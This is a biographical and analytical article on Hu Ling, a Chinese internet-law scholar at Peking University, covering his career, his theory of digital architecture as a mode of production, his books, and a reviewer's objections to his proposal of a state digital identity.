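# Hu Ling (胡凌), scholar of internet law at Peking University: career and work

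## Who is Hu Ling, and how did he come to teach at Peking University?

Hu Ling (胡凌, born 1982) is a Chinese scholar of legal theory and internet law. Internet law (网络法), also called cyberlaw, is the law of online activity and, more broadly, the study of how law, software and markets govern it. Hu took his first two degrees at Peking University Law School in Beijing. He then earned a doctorate at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) and taught for about a decade at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE) before returning to Peking University Law School, where he is an associate professor.

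Hu is notable for an account of digital platforms that starts from economics rather than from rights or statutes. In a notice for one of his books, Peking University Law School says he treats the internet as a mode of production, Marx's term for the way an economy organises labour, tools and ownership. Hu argues that internet firms changed that organisation first, by getting labour, goods and data to move more freely, and that the law then had to adjust. In *数字架构与法律*, a review of Hu's 2024 book of the same name (*Digital Architecture and Law*), Sharma disagrees with much of this but expects scholars to be arguing with the book for years. According to *Ling Hu*, an undated Peking University profile, he has published more than sixty papers in Chinese and foreign journals.

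### Beijing and Hong Kong, 2000–2011

Hu comes from Shenyang, the capital of Liaoning province in north-east China, according to the author's note in *相变* (2024) ("Phase transformation"), his article on property rules. He entered Peking University Law School in September 2000 and took his bachelor's degree in law in July 2004, then studied for a master's in jurisprudence from that September to July 2006, according to *Hu Ling* (2021), his old staff page at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. Jurisprudence is the general theory of law, which covers what makes a rule a legal rule and how law relates to politics, morals and the economy. It remained his official subject in Shanghai, where his courses included internet law.

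From September 2006 to December 2011 he studied for his doctorate in Hong Kong. Some descriptions wrongly place this degree at Peking University. The University of Hong Kong's Faculty of Law lists him as a 2011 PhD graduate in its *List of thesis titles and placement information of RPg graduates* (2023). SUFE, Peking University and Routledge, the publisher of his English-language book, also place the degree in Hong Kong.

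His thesis is titled *Shaping the Virtual State: Internet Content Regulation in China (1994–2009)*. China made its first full connection to the global internet in 1994, so the thesis covers the rules on what people could publish and read online during roughly the first fifteen years of the Chinese internet. Its focus on the state was unusual for the faculty. According to the same list, four other research students graduated with theses on the internet between 1999 and 2010, and all four wrote about commerce: patents for internet business methods, e-commerce law in Thailand, an alternative model of e-commerce law, and the legal difficulties of e-business in the United States and China.

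Hu was already publishing as a student. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics later selected eight articles as representative of his work, and six of them appeared between 2009 and 2011. One of those six, on how China governs its internet service providers, was published in *The China Quarterly*, a leading English-language journal of Chinese studies.

### Shanghai, from 2012

Hu began teaching at SUFE's law school in April 2012. That year he spoke at the Chinese Internet Research Conference, under the name Henry Hu, about deregulation and network convergence, the merging of telephone, television and internet services onto the same networks. The USC U.S.-China Institute's *Chinese Internet Research Conference 2012* lists him as both an associate professor and an assistant professor; the lower rank is more likely because he was new to the job. The institute also said he was finishing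 a book on internet governance in China. His first book came out in 2016.

At SUFE he taught jurisprudence and internet law to undergraduates and a jurisprudence course to graduate students. He rose to associate professor and assistant dean, and then to vice dean, a post he held for five years according to RegHorizon's *Hu Ling*, a short biography. He probably became vice dean no earlier than 2014, because his staff page still lists him as assistant dean and the newest article on it is from that year. He had left Shanghai by April 2022, so his five years as vice dean began no later than spring 2017.

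### The move to Peking University

Hu moved from SUFE to Peking University between early 2021 and the spring of 2022. The law journal 法学家 put his article on facial recognition, *刷脸* ("Face scanning"), online in March 2021. It still lists him as an associate professor at SUFE (Hu, 2021). On 22 and 29 April 2022 he was a commentator at two online lectures on digital platforms and Chinese law by Jane K. Winn, a law professor at the University of Washington. Peking University Law School's announcement of the lectures, *全球教席“云课堂”46-47讲* (2022), lists him as an associate professor at the school.

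The later limit is firm, but the earlier one is slightly uncertain, since journals often print the post an author held when the article went to press, and Hu may have left slightly before it appeared. His SUFE staff page doesn't help narrow the gap. It is dated 23 July 2021 and lists him as teaching there "to the present", but the text is plainly several years older.

So, about fifteen years after his master's degree, Hu returned to the law school that had trained him. Peking University had meanwhile been investing in his field. In September 2013 it set up a research base for e-commerce law. Peking University Law School's *电子商务法专业方向* (2018), the prospectus for a specialism in that subject, describes the base as the first in China to join government, business, universities and researchers in one alliance. Dai Xin, another internet lawyer, who chaired the two lectures in 2022, also came from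 the coast. Dai signed *重新发现社会规范* ("Rediscovering social norms", 2019) as a professor at Ocean University of China in Qingdao, and by April 2022 held a tenured associate professorship at Peking University.

In its notice for Hu's English-language book, which Routledge published in 2024, Peking University Law School lists him as an associate professor and doctoral supervisor (副教授, 博士生导师). The second title indicates some seniority, because Chinese universities long let only full professors supervise doctoral students. A major project of the National Social Science Fund, the main state funder of social science in China, supported his article on property rules. More recently, RegHorizon has listed AI law first among his research areas, where Routledge had listed cyberlaw.

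Outside the university, Hu has held posts in several law societies, the official associations through which Chinese legal scholars and practitioners organise research and meetings. There are two lists of these posts, an older one from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics and a newer one in his Peking University profile. The profile must date from after his move to Peking University, and probably from before his two 2024 books, since the only book it mentions is the one from 2016.

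| Body | SUFE staff page (July 2021, text from about 2014) | Peking University profile (undated, 2021 or later) |
|---|---|---|
| China Law Society, comparative law association | Director | Director |
| Shanghai Law Society, foreign and comparative law association | Executive director | Vice president |
| Shanghai Law Society, a second association, apparently for law and society | Director | Not listed |
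| Yangpu District Law Society, Shanghai | Not listed | Executive director |

"Director" in these lists most likely translates 理事, a member of an association's council rather than its head. Hu has had a steady interest in comparative law, and he went from council member to vice president of the Shanghai association in that field. Yangpu is the Shanghai district where SUFE has its main campus. He may have given up the Shanghai posts now that he works in Beijing, but the profile is undated, so it doesn't show whether he still holds them.

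### Internet law in China, and "code is law"

Hu trained at a time when China had few internet statutes for a lawyer to study. According to Dai, there were few formal rules for the first two decades and more, and officials, academics and the public tended to blame online disputes on an incomplete legal system. The obvious remedy seemed to be more law, so that the internet would no longer be "a place outside the law", in the official phrase. The state then legislated quickly, passing the Cybersecurity Law in 2016 and the E-Commerce Law in 2018. It also put a central leading group in charge of cybersecurity and stepped up enforcement in areas including online content, copyright, consumer protection, unfair competition and internet finance.

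The Personal Information Protection Law followed on 20 August 2021, during the months when Hu was changing universities, and took effect that November. In the slides *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用*, Wang calls it the first Chinese statute to deal specifically and comprehensively with personal information. The Civil Code had covered only information that can identify a person. The new law added information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, because data without a name, address or telephone number can still greatly affect someone's life. In 2023 the Party and government leadership named "digital law" (数字法学) among the new disciplines that law schools should develop faster.

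But the Chinese internet had some order before statutes of this kind existed, so they cannot explain it. People bought and sold, firms grew very large, and the authorities kept considerable control over what appeared online. Dai points out that internet law theory had insisted from the beginning on looking beyond the law for the sources of such order. Dai is interested in social norms, while the best-known version of the theory emphasizes software.

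Lawrence Lessig, an American constitutional lawyer, proposed it in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Online, architecture (架构) means the software, hardware and default settings that determine what users can do in a given space.

Several things can discourage fake customer reviews on a shopping site. Sellers can face legal fines for posting them, other customers can jeer at the obvious ones, and the price of buying them by the hundred may put some sellers off. The site can also show the review box only to accounts with a recorded purchase, which prevents most fakes from being written, so nobody has to catch or punish anyone. But this setting also silences people with an honest complaint and no recorded purchase, such as someone who received the product as a gift, and they have no judge to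 appeal to. Lessig's slogan "code is law" refers to this kind of control, in which a few lines of software act as a rule set by whoever writes them.

Lessig worried about liberty because a company can rewrite its software overnight, without the public debate that laws go through or the risk that a court will strike the change down. Scholars soon applied the framework to China, where the obvious rule-maker to worry about was the state. Karagiannopoulos (2012), for instance, described a government that controls the internet by implicit as well as aggressive means, and suggested that it might be developing its own model, increasingly able to suppress or absorb any serious challenge.

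Hu's thesis on content regulation dates from the same period and also focuses on the state. In his later work, he applies Lessig's insight about architecture to the firms that build it. Sharma sums up the change as a new question: for whom is code law? In the shopping example, a review box that only buyers can use keeps out fake reviews, but it also ties every review to an account, a payment and a date. The site can use that record to rank sellers, recommend goods and charge for advertising. A reader of Lessig would ask how the box affects customers' freedom to speak, while Hu asks who profits from the record and how the firm that built the box came to have a right to that record.

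## How did his research move from regulating the internet to explaining digital production?

Hu's early articles are about how the Chinese state governs the internet and the companies it relies on to do so. The two earliest papers that Shanghai University of Finance and Economics lists, both from 2009, deal with models of network governance and with privacy and the production of information. In 2010 Hu wrote about real-name registration, the requirement that people prove their identity before using an online service. In 2011 he published two articles on online opinion, one on its risks and regulation and the other on "pushing hands" (网络推手), promoters whom companies pay to make a product or story popular online.

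His 2011 article on internet service providers (ISPs), the companies that connect homes and offices to the internet, appeared in *The China Quarterly* under the name Henry L. Hu. The email address below that name is also on Hu Ling's Shanghai staff page, so the two are the same person. In *The Political Economy of Governing ISPs in China*, Hu (2011) argues that Chinese ISPs are dependent rather than neutral intermediaries, because the government uses them to reach its regulatory goals.

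He compares them with three American ideas about how a network should work. Under the end-to-end argument, the network only carries data, and the computers at its edges process it. Under the layers principle, the law should deal with a problem at the layer of the network where it arises, so it shouldn't interfere with data transmission to suppress a text. The third idea, Jonathan Zittrain's "generative internet", is that the internet is valuable because anyone can add software or content that nobody planned. An ISP that filters on official orders conflicts with all three.

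Hu gives the example of a 2007 lawsuit against Shanghai Telecom, which had blocked Du Dongjin's personal site, hosted on a foreign server. Du asked the company to restore access and to reveal its blacklist and blocking mechanism. The court found for the company because its contract with Du did not guarantee that he could visit any particular website. An ordinary service contract had protected the filtering system from scrutiny, and Hu later found that contracts protected platforms in much the same way.

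Hu expected the policy of network convergence to make matters worse. It would turn the networks of the State Administration for Radio, Film and Television into a new type of ISP, and the agency already controlled how companies made and broadcast video programmes.

### The dispute between Qihoo 360 and Tencent

The fight between Qihoo 360 and Tencent gave Hu a case in which two private companies, rather than officials, decided what could run on people's computers. Tencent owned QQ, China's dominant instant-messaging program, and Qihoo made security software. According to Teng (滕) in the case study *奇虎 360*, Qihoo released its first security product in July 2006, years after its main rivals, made its security products permanently free, and used the large audience this attracted to become a platform.

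In 2010 Qihoo accused QQ of looking through users' private files and released a tool that changed how QQ worked. Tencent then stopped QQ from running on computers with Qihoo's software, so users had to choose between the two programs. Li (2012) recalls in *The IP battle between Qihoo and Tencent steps into a new stage* that both companies had hundreds of millions of users and that the public worried the fight would get out of control.

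Hu took up the dispute in his 2012 article on security, privacy and the future of the internet, and later cited the dispute as a well-known example of a refusal to deal. The article's title recalls Zittrain's book *The Future of the Internet – And How to Stop It*, which Hu had used in 2011. Zittrain warned that a computer that can run any software can also run harmful software, and that worried users would accept locked devices for safety.

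Hu reasoned similarly in October 2014, in a commentary for the news site Caixin on the Supreme People's Court's ruling in the case. The court had upheld Tencent's earlier victory over Qihoo, which had sued it for abusing a dominant market position. According to Alicia (2014), who summarised the commentary for the university's website, Hu saw the dispute as a struggle over which company would protect users in an insecure environment. On an open desktop, any program can interfere with another. He thought only a strong, secure system such as Apple's iOS, which manages the relations between the programs running on it, could avoid such fights.

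Hu agreed with the court that antitrust law should be applied with restraint in a fast-moving industry, but he doubted one of its reasons, that users could easily replace QQ with another means of communication. He pointed out that switching is hard for an individual because a circle of friends rarely moves together. He still opposed intervention because a new product might unexpectedly displace the old one. He thought courts should police unfair competition after the fact, and that to do this well they had to understand data as a means of production.

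### Architecture as a way of producing value

Hu turned this interest in data into a general theory. In *论赛博空间的架构及其法律意蕴* (2018) ("On the architecture of cyberspace and its legal implications"), he describes three versions of it, numbered like software releases.

Version 1.0 is Lessig's point that code regulates behaviour. In version 2.0 code also produces value, because the software that limits what people can do also brings them together and turns their activity into something a firm can sell. Version 3.0 joins control to production through accounts, data and scores. A ride-hailing driver's account, for example, ties every trip to one person, and the trips produce data about demand and the driver's conduct. If the firm turns this data into a score and uses the score to assign work, it both disciplines the driver and matches drivers with passengers better.

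Hu says this framework covers political control as well as commercial production, so his early work on real-name registration fits within it. Officials want verified identities to trace what people do, and firms can use the same identities to build profiles. Dai draws on *超越代码* ("Beyond code"), another article Hu published in 2018, to make this connection. He observes that platforms introduced real-name registration quickly, partly because it suited their own need to govern users, and built systems for checking identities, tracking users and scoring them.

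In the architecture article, Hu also considers where such a space begins and ends. A screen once marked the boundary fairly clearly, but sensors and cameras now extend the architecture into physical places. His example is a shop with a Qihoo camera that broadcasts live video. Customers may enter the architecture just by walking in, and the legal question is whether the shop must tell them. He maps these boundaries horizontally, across scenes (the settings in which people act), and vertically, across technical layers.

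This is also why he prefers the term "architectural enterprise" to "platform". He thinks "platform" suggests a flat surface on which other people trade. Economists can explain how such a market brings buyers and sellers together, but Hu thinks they don't explain how the firm keeps order among loosely connected strangers. For example, the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi hid trip details from drivers so that they couldn't refuse unattractive journeys. It also routed calls through virtual numbers to prevent harassment. Didi did not treat these drivers as employees, yet Hu says such workers are managed and monitored far more than workers in traditional firms.

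Hu argues that large platforms spend money on architecture to prevent disputes that would cost them money later, so he does not accept that they are only trying to escape responsibility. But designing the rules this way also gives a firm power over everyone who uses its platform.

### Who may change the settings?

According to Hu, the law protected the growth of this power mainly through opt-out and informed consent. In the physical world, people usually learn the terms before choosing to take part. Early internet firms instead brought in works and other resources first and let the owners object later, because asking everyone in advance would have been slow. The firms treated personal data similarly, so collection became the default.

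Users' right to leave a service is weaker than it looks. A 2013 regulation required services to let users close their accounts, but Hu says the authorities only pushed for this in 2017, after reviewing the main services' terms. Even then, they did not settle whether firms would permanently delete the data or how anyone could check. Standard user agreements also gave firms a permanent right to use whatever users created.

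Informed consent has a related problem. Hardly anyone reads a user agreement, which Hu compares to a notice posted at the entrance to the firm's architecture. When regulators demand more disclosure, the agreement gets longer, but users must still accept everything or leave. Hu would rather give people more practical control over the software. He distinguishes four grades of control and sees disputes between users and firms as arguments over which grade a court or legislature will choose.

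Two of his seven cases show how much depends on the grade. In one, a user wants the news app Toutiao to copy all their posts from Weibo, a microblogging service, in one go. In the other, a video site detects that a viewer's browser blocks advertisements and refuses to play the video. The grades would lead to roughly these results:

| Grade of user control | Moving Weibo posts | Blocking advertisements |
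|---|---|---|
| 1. The user must accept the basic functions and default settings of an infrastructure, and the firm need not disclose how it works | Weibo can bar Toutiao's tool without explaining how it does so | The site can refuse the viewer without explaining how it detects the blocker |
| 2. The user can learn basic technical facts, then accept the settings or leave | Weibo explains the restriction, and a user who leaves can't take the posts along in bulk | The site explains that it detects blockers, and the viewer accepts the advertisements or leaves |
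| 3. The user can change some settings if the firm allows it, and may bear responsibility for the choice | Weibo offers an export tool on its own terms | The site offers a version without advertisements on its own terms |
| 4. The user can change even basic settings without the firm's permission | The user lets Toutiao copy the posts | The viewer keeps the blocker on and the site must still play the video |

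Hu thinks the law usually favours the firm in both situations. In the Weibo case, it protects the property rights that the firm acquired by investing in the service, even though the user wrote the posts. In the video case, it accepts advertising as a legitimate business model. The fourth grade has drawbacks too, because a firm whose users can change its software has to do more to help and monitor them.

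A legal victory for viewers might not last. Hu notes that video sites can replace the advertisements at the start of a video with ones in the middle that blockers can't remove. A site can therefore change its software again after a court has ruled, which supports his view that formal rights matter less than control of the software.

### Basic services and the movement of data

In *从开放资源到基础服务* (2019) ("From open resources to basic services"), Hu moves from the individual user to the market. He divides a platform into resources, data, algorithms and basic services. His main addition is basic services, of which he lists nine: payment, logistics, identity checks, credit ratings, finance, dispute resolution, management of behaviour, data storage and analysis, and technical support.

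He argues that these services mattered especially in China because the existing infrastructure served small traders and individuals poorly. State-owned companies often ran it and were slow to respond to new technology. Private platforms built their own services, and the state later recognised some in law and required licences for others, including payment and credit reporting. The licences favoured firms that had entered early. Newcomers had to buy their way in or depend on a large platform.

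Hu applies the same reasoning to legal liability. If the law requires every platform to check content as thoroughly as the largest can afford to, small firms will leave the market or move onto a large platform. Large platforms that campaign against stricter liability may therefore gain from it. Lower liability would let more firms compete but give regulators more risks to manage.

In the article, Hu also departs from his 2014 advice that courts should keep order by policing unfair competition. He now thought their rulings had made platforms more closed. Around 2012, most courts awarded about 400,000 yuan in such cases, far less than a rival could gain by taking another firm's content or data. Since damages didn't deter anyone, platforms protected themselves with technical barriers and exclusive contracts. Hu dates the start of competition between whole platforms to the Qihoo–Tencent dispute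 and notes that Tencent saw the value of working with outside developers only after that dispute.

His remedy is to let users take their data from one platform to another. Platforms would then have to improve their services to keep users, and a new firm with a good algorithm could attract data without scraping it. The user with the Weibo posts would move much closer to the fourth grade of control. Hu concedes that moving more data creates security risks, and he does not want China to go as far as the European Union's right to data portability. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 later gave people a limited right to have their data transferred.

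### Faces, algorithms and property

In *刷脸* (2021), Hu applies the theory to the first part of his accounts–data–scores framework. He treats face recognition as a legal identity system, because a face scan can open an account in cyberspace. People have always used faces to recognise one another, so in that respect the technology continues an old social practice.

Face recognition gives power over identification to whoever runs the system. A guard checking an identity card needs only the visitor and the card, but a face-recognition system compares the visitor with a stored record, so the visitor no longer carries the proof. Hu is mainly concerned that such systems can automatically combine personal information from different places, which may lead to discrimination. A rule that only requires consent to the scan would not cover this later use.

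He treats recommendation algorithms in a similar way in *作为规则的推荐算法* ("Recommendation algorithms as rules", 2023). Some algorithms directly serve production by moving goods, labour and information through a market, while others play a supporting role and are closer to public infrastructure. How far an algorithm becomes a rule depends partly on how regulators delegate governing to platforms, so the theory still includes the state, the subject of his early articles.

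The 2024 article on property, *相变*, makes his broadest claim about law. Hu argues that a property right emerges once economic conditions have produced people with an interest in claiming it, and that scholars can't create one by arguing for it. In his view, no property rule that goes against the way production works can take hold. Some scholars ask whether existing property law covers a particular virtual object, such as a game item or an account, and others try to define in general what deserves protection as property in the digital age. Hu thinks both approaches miss why property rights appear.

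When production changes greatly, the law must therefore first break old rules so that labour, goods and information can move cheaply out of their old settings, and then establish new rules about who may keep and use what. Hu had given an example in 2019. Large platforms had grown by undermining the owners of music and films, but once they had acquired big licensed libraries of their own, they wanted strong copyright protection.

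The theory explains why the same companies could oppose property rules in one decade and defend them in the next. It is harder to test as a general law, because one can always say that a failed right did not suit production. It is also hard to reconcile with Hu's own proposals. If arguments don't create rights, his case for letting users move their data can succeed only when enough powerful interests also want this.

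### Dai Xin's case for social norms

Hu's article on basic services and Dai's article on social norms appeared one after the other in the February 2019 issue of *Academic Monthly* (学术月刊). Dai argues that legal scholars of the internet concentrate on code, while economists and political scientists concentrate on platforms and markets. He thinks both groups neglect social norms, by which he means the pressure people feel from what others do and expect. People may come to believe in a norm, fear the punishment for breaking it, or use it as a clue to how others will behave.

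Some of his examples are difficult to explain through architecture alone, because people who own no infrastructure change how a rule works in practice. When Chinese platforms filter keywords, users develop shared, similar-sounding substitutes, which let them discuss things the law never clearly meant to ban. Users also expose and mock writers who plagiarise, which can hurt more than the modest legal penalty.

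Dai's argument also affects Hu's account of how internet firms grew. Hu emphasises that firms gathered works without clear permission, which he calls their "illegal rise". Dai points to a norm of sharing among users, who uploaded and copied works freely because they thought it acceptable. Without that norm, the firms would have had far fewer works to gather.

Hu and Dai also explain weak privacy protection differently. Hu says that architecture made data collection the default. Dai adds that ordinary users at first knew little about how firms used their data, and that a norm against collecting personal information on a large scale was slow to form because public bodies had long done it. Both explanations can be true. Hu's supports changing the defaults, but Dai's suggests that new defaults will work better if people also come to expect privacy.

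Hu has an answer to Dai, because he thinks platforms help produce norms. In the 2019 article he says that social networks run for profit changed how people treat one another and spread a culture of "likes" and check-ins. He also wrote an article on scoring, algorithms and norms as sources of power in digital society (数字社会权力的来源). Dai agrees that identity checks, tracking and scores help norms form and last. But Dai also gives users a part in making those norms, which is easy to overlook when Hu describes people mainly as resources that a firm organises.

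## What do his three books argue, and how have they been received?

Hu published his first book in 2016, while he was teaching in Shanghai. Peking University gives the title in English as *Exploring the Political and Economic Origins of Internet Law*. The Chinese title appears to be 探寻网络法的政治经济起源, and the publisher appears to be Shanghai University of Finance and Economics Press. That year he also published an essay in the magazine 文化纵横 on the "illegal rise" (非法兴起) of the Chinese internet, and both of his later books start from that idea.

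The later books both appeared in 2024. 数字架构与法律 (*Digital Architecture and Law*), from Peking University Press, sets out Hu's general theory in fifteen chapters. Its subtitle translates as "The Internet's Mechanisms of Control and Production". *Dynamics in Chinese Digital Commons*, a 184-page study in English from Routledge, has a 2025 copyright date, but the Australian bookseller Abbey's dates the hardback to 9 December 2024.

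Reviews are scarce. The only one easy to find in either language is by Nishant Dilip Sharma, a doctoral candidate at O.P. Jindal Global University in India, who reviewed the 2024 Chinese book for the Harvard-Yenching Institute. His review is also the main source for the book's contents, though Hu's articles supply many of the steps in the argument.

### The illegal rise

The first part of *Digital Architecture and Law* covers the history of China's large internet firms. In Sharma's summary, these firms gathered data by questionable means, grew, and then successfully lobbied for the law to accept what they had built. Hu calls the early stage "primitive accumulation", Marx's term for the seizure of land and other resources that gave the first capitalists their starting capital.

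"Illegal" slightly overstates what Hu means, because the law was often still unsettled. The safe harbour, a rule from American copyright law, gave some legal protection to the practice of taking works first and letting owners object later. It broadly protects a host that removes a work once the owner complains. A music site could draw an audience with songs its users had uploaded while the record companies were still looking for the copies. In his 2018 article on architecture, Hu notes that an owner might withdraw from one such site but eventually decide to embrace the internet.

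In his 2019 article on basic services, Hu describes how Chinese internet legislation normally develops. Officials let a new type of business run for a year or two, until a few very large firms have emerged, and only then set technical standards and conditions of entry. By then, a firm that took the early legal risk is big enough to meet the conditions. Hu generalised this sequence in his 2024 article on property rules.

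Sharma writes that, in the last step, the firms got the law to "ratify" their empires, which makes the outcome sound more one-sided than it does in Hu's articles. In 2018 Hu observed that platforms' duties to the state were coming to resemble those of traditional media gatekeepers, while their private-law ties to the people working and posting on them stayed loose. This looks more like a bargain in which the firms kept the resources and officials gained someone to hold responsible for what happened online.

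### From accounts to enclosure

The second part of the book explains how firms keep the users they have gathered. Hu had earlier written about accounts, data and scores. According to Sharma, he now describes four elements: accounts, data pools, algorithms and scoring systems.

The pool and the algorithm let the firm set its own standard of work. Data on a food courier's deliveries goes into a pool with everyone else's, and the algorithm uses the pool to predict how long a trip should take. If the food is late, the courier's score falls, and a low score brings worse orders. So the courier hurries and accepts unattractive trips, and the firm gets faster deliveries without raising pay or having a manager give instructions. Sharma describes this as a fusion of Michel Foucault's concept of discipline, in which people who know they are under observation correct their own behaviour, with Marx's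 idea that owners keep part of the value workers produce.

The same process makes it hard to leave. Five years of good scores are useless on a rival app if the courier can't transfer them. The pool also makes any one person's departure unimportant to the firm because, as Hu pointed out in 2019, a large collection of data is far more useful than a single user's records.

In the third part, Hu calls the result a "digital enclosure" (数字圈地运动), comparing it to the way English landowners fenced off fields that villagers had farmed and grazed in common. Online, many people together produce the posts, reviews, trading records and reputations that make a site worth visiting, but the firm decides who may copy them, link to them or carry them elsewhere. Sharma describes these closed spaces as fiefdoms in a "digital feudal economy". The comparison with enclosure is imperfect because villagers lost the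 land itself, while users can still read and add to what they wrote but cannot use it anywhere else.

Hu's 2019 article also gives a reason people willingly join closed platforms. He called a platform closed if it obstructs the free movement of resources and data to the outside, and he counted Apple's iOS, the shopping site Taobao, WeChat and Weibo among the platforms where such movement is difficult. Developers still flock to iOS because Apple keeps improving the services they depend on. An open system with poor services may attract fewer developers and leave them fighting one another. Any remedy for enclosure therefore has to open the platform without ruining the services that attracted people to it.

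### Why Hu doubts antitrust law

Sharma says Hu criticises antitrust law at length, although it looks like the natural remedy. Hu's main example is again the Qihoo 360–Tencent dispute. He argues that courts repeatedly struggle to measure dominance online and end up using antitrust reasoning to protect corporate property and approve the expansion of platforms.

The difficulty begins with defining the market, which judges must do before they can decide whether a firm dominates it. They usually ask what customers would switch to if the product became worse or more expensive. But a messaging program may be free to its users while advertisers and other businesses pay to reach them, so judges have to consider several connected markets, and the users' side has no price to compare. If they define the market broadly, even a program with hundreds of millions of users can look like one choice among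 many. Hu wrote in 2019 that accusations of abuse in China tended to fail at this stage.

He gave political reasons too. The government wanted a strong digital economy to compete with other countries, so it tolerated expansion. Officials had quietly let companies bundle services and link accounts across them. Uber's Chinese business had merged with Didi, and the delivery company Meituan with the review site Dianping, unobstructed. Hu concluded that a charge of abusing a dominant position was unlikely to succeed in China.

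Later events partly contradicted him on that point. In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominance by stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. Hu had complained about such exclusive terms, among other barriers, in 2019, so antitrust enforcement can at least partly open a closed platform.

His objection to the remedy has held up better. In 2019 he argued that splitting up large firms or raising their costs would not repair the structure of platform markets. If a regulator divided a social network in two, each half could still refuse to let users take their posts and contacts to the other. Fining a delivery platform would not let couriers take their scores elsewhere. Hu wants people, goods and data to be able to move between platforms, and he would worry less about a large firm that allowed this than about a small one that did not.

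### Interconnection and a state digital identity

In the book, Hu proposes that the government intervene to open closed platforms to one another, a solution called interconnection (互联互通). Sharma says the state would intervene by providing a unified digital identity.

Each platform now issues its own accounts, and a user's history is tied to the account. Someone who sells on one site therefore starts with no record on another. If both sites recognised the same public identity, the seller could prove that the record on the first site was theirs, and the second site could take it into account. The state would take over identity checks, which Hu listed in 2019 as one of nine basic services through which platforms hold their users. By doing so, it would guarantee factor mobility, the free movement of labour, goods and data.

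But even with a common identity, the first site must release the record in a form the second can read, and the second must agree to trust it. Interconnection therefore also needs rules on data formats, links and refusals to deal, and the firms would have strong reasons to resist them.

The proposal is also a marked change from his 2019 article, in which Hu wanted to let users transfer their own data and described his programme as a kind of deregulation. He suggested starting with a trusted group of platforms that had strong encryption and then adding others. But he also argued in that article that public authorities have to provide protection as a common good, because private lawsuits do little against organised gangs that trade in personal information. One could defend a state identity system on similar grounds, as a service that everyone needs but no single platform has an interest in sharing.

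In Hu's account, the state takes over the architecture that it regulates and becomes a "platform-type state" (平台型国家). Sharma explains that such a state pools data to strengthen the centre and turns the country into a single administrative platform with several tiers. A ministry could then see a county office's records directly, where it once relied on reports that each level of government had summarised for the next. Similarly, a ride-hailing company can see every trip without relying on reports from its drivers.

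### Sharma's objections

Sharma first considers the liberal objection that this would give the state enormous powers of surveillance. Hu anticipates this objection, arguing that states have moved from severe punishment after the event to prevention, which requires them to know more in advance. Sharma adds that people in China may see the state less as a threat than as a source of security. These points help explain why officials would want the system and why many citizens might accept it, but neither limits what officials could do with it.

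Sharma's own criticism is that a public identity would free data and labour only if the state had no interests of its own, and Hu acknowledges that it has some. Sharma expects a government to put political legitimacy and security ahead of the free movement of resources, which would make the unified identity the purest form of the fief it was supposed to break open.

Hu's earlier work strengthens this objection. In 2019 he wrote that regulators face a dilemma in licensing services such as payment, because too many licences bring disorder and too few concentrate the market. He found that regulators usually preferred to risk concentration because they valued social order. He doesn't seem to explain why an officially run identity system would turn out differently.

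A compulsory state identity could also easily fall into the lowest of Hu's four grades of user control, and people could not switch to a competitor. To answer Sharma, Hu would need to say what users could see, refuse and correct, and who could overrule the agency in charge.

Sharma also questions Hu's division of roles, in which capital extracts value from data and the state keeps order. China designated data a factor of production in 2020, alongside inputs such as land and labour, and in 2022 a policy document, the "Data Twenty Measures", established tradable property rights over it. The state now helps turn data into wealth, a role Hu's theory gives to private capital.

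Hu could reply that he never separated control from production, since he has long argued that one architecture serves both. He also knew that public bodies were entering the data business. In 2019 he wrote that two methods, opening government data and creating data exchanges, had only just begun. He preferred a third, in which users would control the transfer of their own data and share in the benefits. This partly answers the objection, because public involvement in data markets need not repeat what the platforms did if the gains go back to the people who produced the data. But giving the state custody of identity does not settle who receives the gains.

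Finally, Sharma objects that the book contains little about how workers exercise considerable agency in making a living on the platforms and may well keep the firms in check. Much the same gap is apparent from Dai Xin's work on social norms.

Hu has paid some attention to workers. In 2019 he wanted the law to protect their freedom to switch platforms and to review standard contracts that unfairly tie them down. A footnote in the same article mentions the guilds on live-streaming platforms, which act as agents for performers and can negotiate with the platform. In 2018, however, he deliberately discussed users only as consumers, not as labourers, for reasons of space and theme. Freedom to leave gives a worker some bargaining power, but it is a right granted by someone else, and it tells us little about what couriers or drivers can win by acting together while staying on a platform. On this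 point Sharma's criticism mostly stands, although the guilds suggest that Hu had material for an answer.

Despite these objections, Sharma ranks the book among the most fully developed accounts of its kind in Chinese, and particularly admires how its theory of platforms as a mode of production is also a theory of the law that sustains them. This is one reviewer's opinion, so it doesn't show how Chinese lawyers received the book.

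### The English-language book

*Dynamics in Chinese Digital Commons* complements the account of enclosure for English readers by examining the commons itself, the online resources that many people produce and use together. Hu includes what people produce on commercial platforms as well as the volunteer-made, freely licensed work, such as Wikipedia, that Western writers often associate with a digital commons. According to Peking University Law School's notice, he emphasises the digital mode of production and the division of power between government and platforms, and uses them to explain how China built its digital economy and kept its cyberspace relatively innovative for twenty years.

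The nine chapter titles that Routledge lists follow the order of his theory. The opening chapters cover the illegal rise and architecture, and the next ones cover collaborative networks, information infrastructure and two types of property rights. The sixth, on "mobility and integration", deals with labour, which Sharma found neglected in the Chinese book. The seventh describes the governance structure as "subcontracting". This probably means that officials leave much of the daily work of regulation to platforms, an arrangement similar to the one Hu had found among internet service providers in 2011. The eighth chapter is on openness and closedness.

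The final chapter is about whether China's digital commons is unique. Hu's articles contain evidence on both sides. In 2019 he stressed that China had poor commercial infrastructure for small traders and few dominant offline companies, which gave internet firms unusual room to build and to take over. But he also described the platform economy as a stage that the internet reached in both China and the West. In 2018 he traced the sharing economy in China and the United States to people who lost their jobs after the 2008 financial crisis and became a flexible workforce for the platforms. Together, these passages suggest that China and the West share the same mode of production, but that it developed under different conditions in China, above all a state that tolerated the firms' early growth and then governed through them.

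## What has he written about artificial intelligence?

Hu is currently researching how AI, as a "productive organization", affects the legal system, according to RegHorizon. The idea follows from his earlier work. A productive organisation brings labour, tools and materials together and decides what each will do. A factory does this through managers, and Hu has long argued that a platform does it through software. He is now studying what happens to the law when AI does more of the organising.

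He was once wary of treating AI as a subject of its own. In his 2019 article on basic services, he complained that labels such as "the age of artificial intelligence" and "the age of big data" describe only parts of the digital economy. They often leave out the platforms, which gather many people's work and use algorithms to make production and trade more automatic. He takes the same approach in his later articles on face recognition and recommendation algorithms, where he examines what each technique does within a system of production.

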